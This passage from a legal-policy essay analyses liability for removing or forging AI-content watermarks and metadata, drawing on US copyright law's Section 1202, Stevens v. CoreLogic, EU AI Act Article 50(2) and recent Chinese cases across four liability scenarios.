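Section 1202 of the American copyright statute is a closer model for marks, because it protects information attached to a work, such as the photographer's name in a picture's metadata. A person who removes this information breaks the law only if they do so intentionally and know, or for a civil claim have reasonable grounds to know, that the removal will encourage, enable or hide copyright infringement.

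A federal appeals court decided Stevens v. CoreLogic (2018) on the second condition. Photographers had sued a company whose property-listing software dropped metadata when it processed their pictures. The court ruled for the company because the photographers could not show that it knew, or had reason to know, that the loss would help infringers. The general possibility of somebody misusing a picture without metadata was not enough.

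This is the same kind of loss as a newspaper's website stripping an AI mark while resizing an illustration. Without an intent requirement, a removal ban would cover the newspaper too. A marking law could not simply copy the reference to infringement, since much AI output has no copyright owner. Deception about the content's origin is the natural replacement:

> No person shall intentionally remove or alter a mark knowing, or having reasonable grounds to know, that this will mislead others about whether AI made the content.

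A newspaper that removed a mark unintentionally would not be liable. Nor would a human rights group that deleted a name from a file's history but kept the statement that AI was involved, or a researcher who stripped marks in a laboratory and published only the detection rates. Someone who stripped the mark from a fabricated picture of a riot and posted it as news would be liable. Much of the evidence of intent would come from the post, because the file cannot provide it.

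The clause would do little about a platform that keeps stripping marks after people complain, because the platform, like CoreLogic, could answer that it had no particular deception in mind. A direct duty to preserve marks, such as California's, is a better rule for platforms because it does not depend on what they expected viewers to believe.

### Four cases

The table shows when a provider would be liable on each basis:

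| Case | Outcome | Fault | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user removes a mark and posts a deepfake | Always | If a competent provider's mark would have survived | If the provider skipped its tests |
| A provider ignores a published weakness | When marks fail | If a reasonable repair existed | If it had to follow up reports and did not |
| A downstream product drops the mark | The product's provider, always | The product's provider, if it should have noticed | The product's provider, if it never tested its own output |
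| A forged mark discredits a real photograph | Only if the required outcome includes the absence of false marks | If the provider left a known and avoidable weakness | If it never assessed forgery |

If a user removes a mark and posts a deepfake, the provider has still met its duty under Article 50(2) as long as the mark was as robust as the state of the art allowed. A company that posts the deepfake without a visible label faces the same maximum fine as a provider. A private user can still be liable under ordinary law, for example for defamation or fraud.

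In March 2026, a Beijing court held an internet user liable for false AI-generated videos, China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports. The videos claimed that a dead livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol and had been pressured to stream for 15 hours a day, and the host's agency sued. The court held that users must check AI-generated content before they publish it, and noted that the defendant had neither labelled the videos nor cited sources. It ordered an apology and compensation. The agency did not need a mark to win, because it knew who had posted the videos and could show that they were false. A missing mark does more harm when viewers have to decide for themselves whether a video is real.

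**A provider ignores a published weakness.** Suppose researchers report to a provider in March that an ordinary upload removes its image watermark, and the provider has done nothing by September. Fault liability fits this case best because an authority can establish when the provider knew, whether a repair existed and what it would have cost. If paraphrasing defeats a text watermark, the provider is not at fault because no good repair exists. If certain secret keys produce too many false positives, as Dao and colleagues found, the provider could have tested its key and replaced it.

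The Code covers this case too, since signatories must act to correct substantiated shortcomings that outsiders report. A provider therefore cannot avoid liability by not looking for problems. But neither the Code nor the Guidelines set a deadline for corrective action. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A regulator could likewise require a provider to explain any delay beyond 90 days.

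**A downstream product drops the mark.** A greeting-card app uses another company's image model, which adds signed metadata and a watermark. The app shrinks each picture heavily before export, which removes both marks. If the app's maker counts as the provider of its own product, it has breached the requirement in Article 50(2) that outputs be marked, because the pictures that reach customers are unmarked. The supplier's tests are no defence, because they were done before the app shrank the pictures.

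The supplier could still owe the app's maker damages if it had promised by contract that the marks would survive such processing. Outcome liability works reasonably well here because the app's maker controls the step that went wrong and can find the fault by running a few exported pictures through a detector. China seems to take a similar view of companies that rely on other companies' models. In the same batch of cases as the Sichuan mini-program, the regulator warned a Jiangsu company whose websites passed questions to several outside models. The company had skipped its own security assessment, and HexCode concludes that such businesses cannot assume the model's developer carries all the legal duties.

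A forged mark can discredit a real photograph. For example, a photographer publishes a genuine picture of police beating a protester, and somebody copies an image generator's watermark onto it and circulates the result as proof that the picture is fake. The sentence in Article 50(2) that requires marking does not help the photographer, because it covers only the generator's own output. The robustness requirement does help, because it covers deliberate attacks. The provider would be in breach if its watermark was easier to forge than the state of the art allowed.

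Most existing watermarks can be forged, so the provider will often have a good defence. A process duty would help the photographer more. The law could require a provider to investigate disputed detection results, compare the picture with any log it keeps, and publish a correction if the mark looks forged. This would cost little because few people would need it, and it would apply even when the provider had done nothing wrong.

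The forger is the person most clearly at fault. China's ban on forging labels covers this conduct, and Chinese police have already punished similar conduct that involved no mark. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a man in Yangzhou who falsely claimed that a company's official video of a drifting car was AI-generated. His was one of 14 published cases, and most of the people involved received administrative penalties. The company could vouch for its own video, but a photographer whose picture carries a forged watermark has to persuade people that the detector's result is misleading, and the original camera file may be the only evidence.
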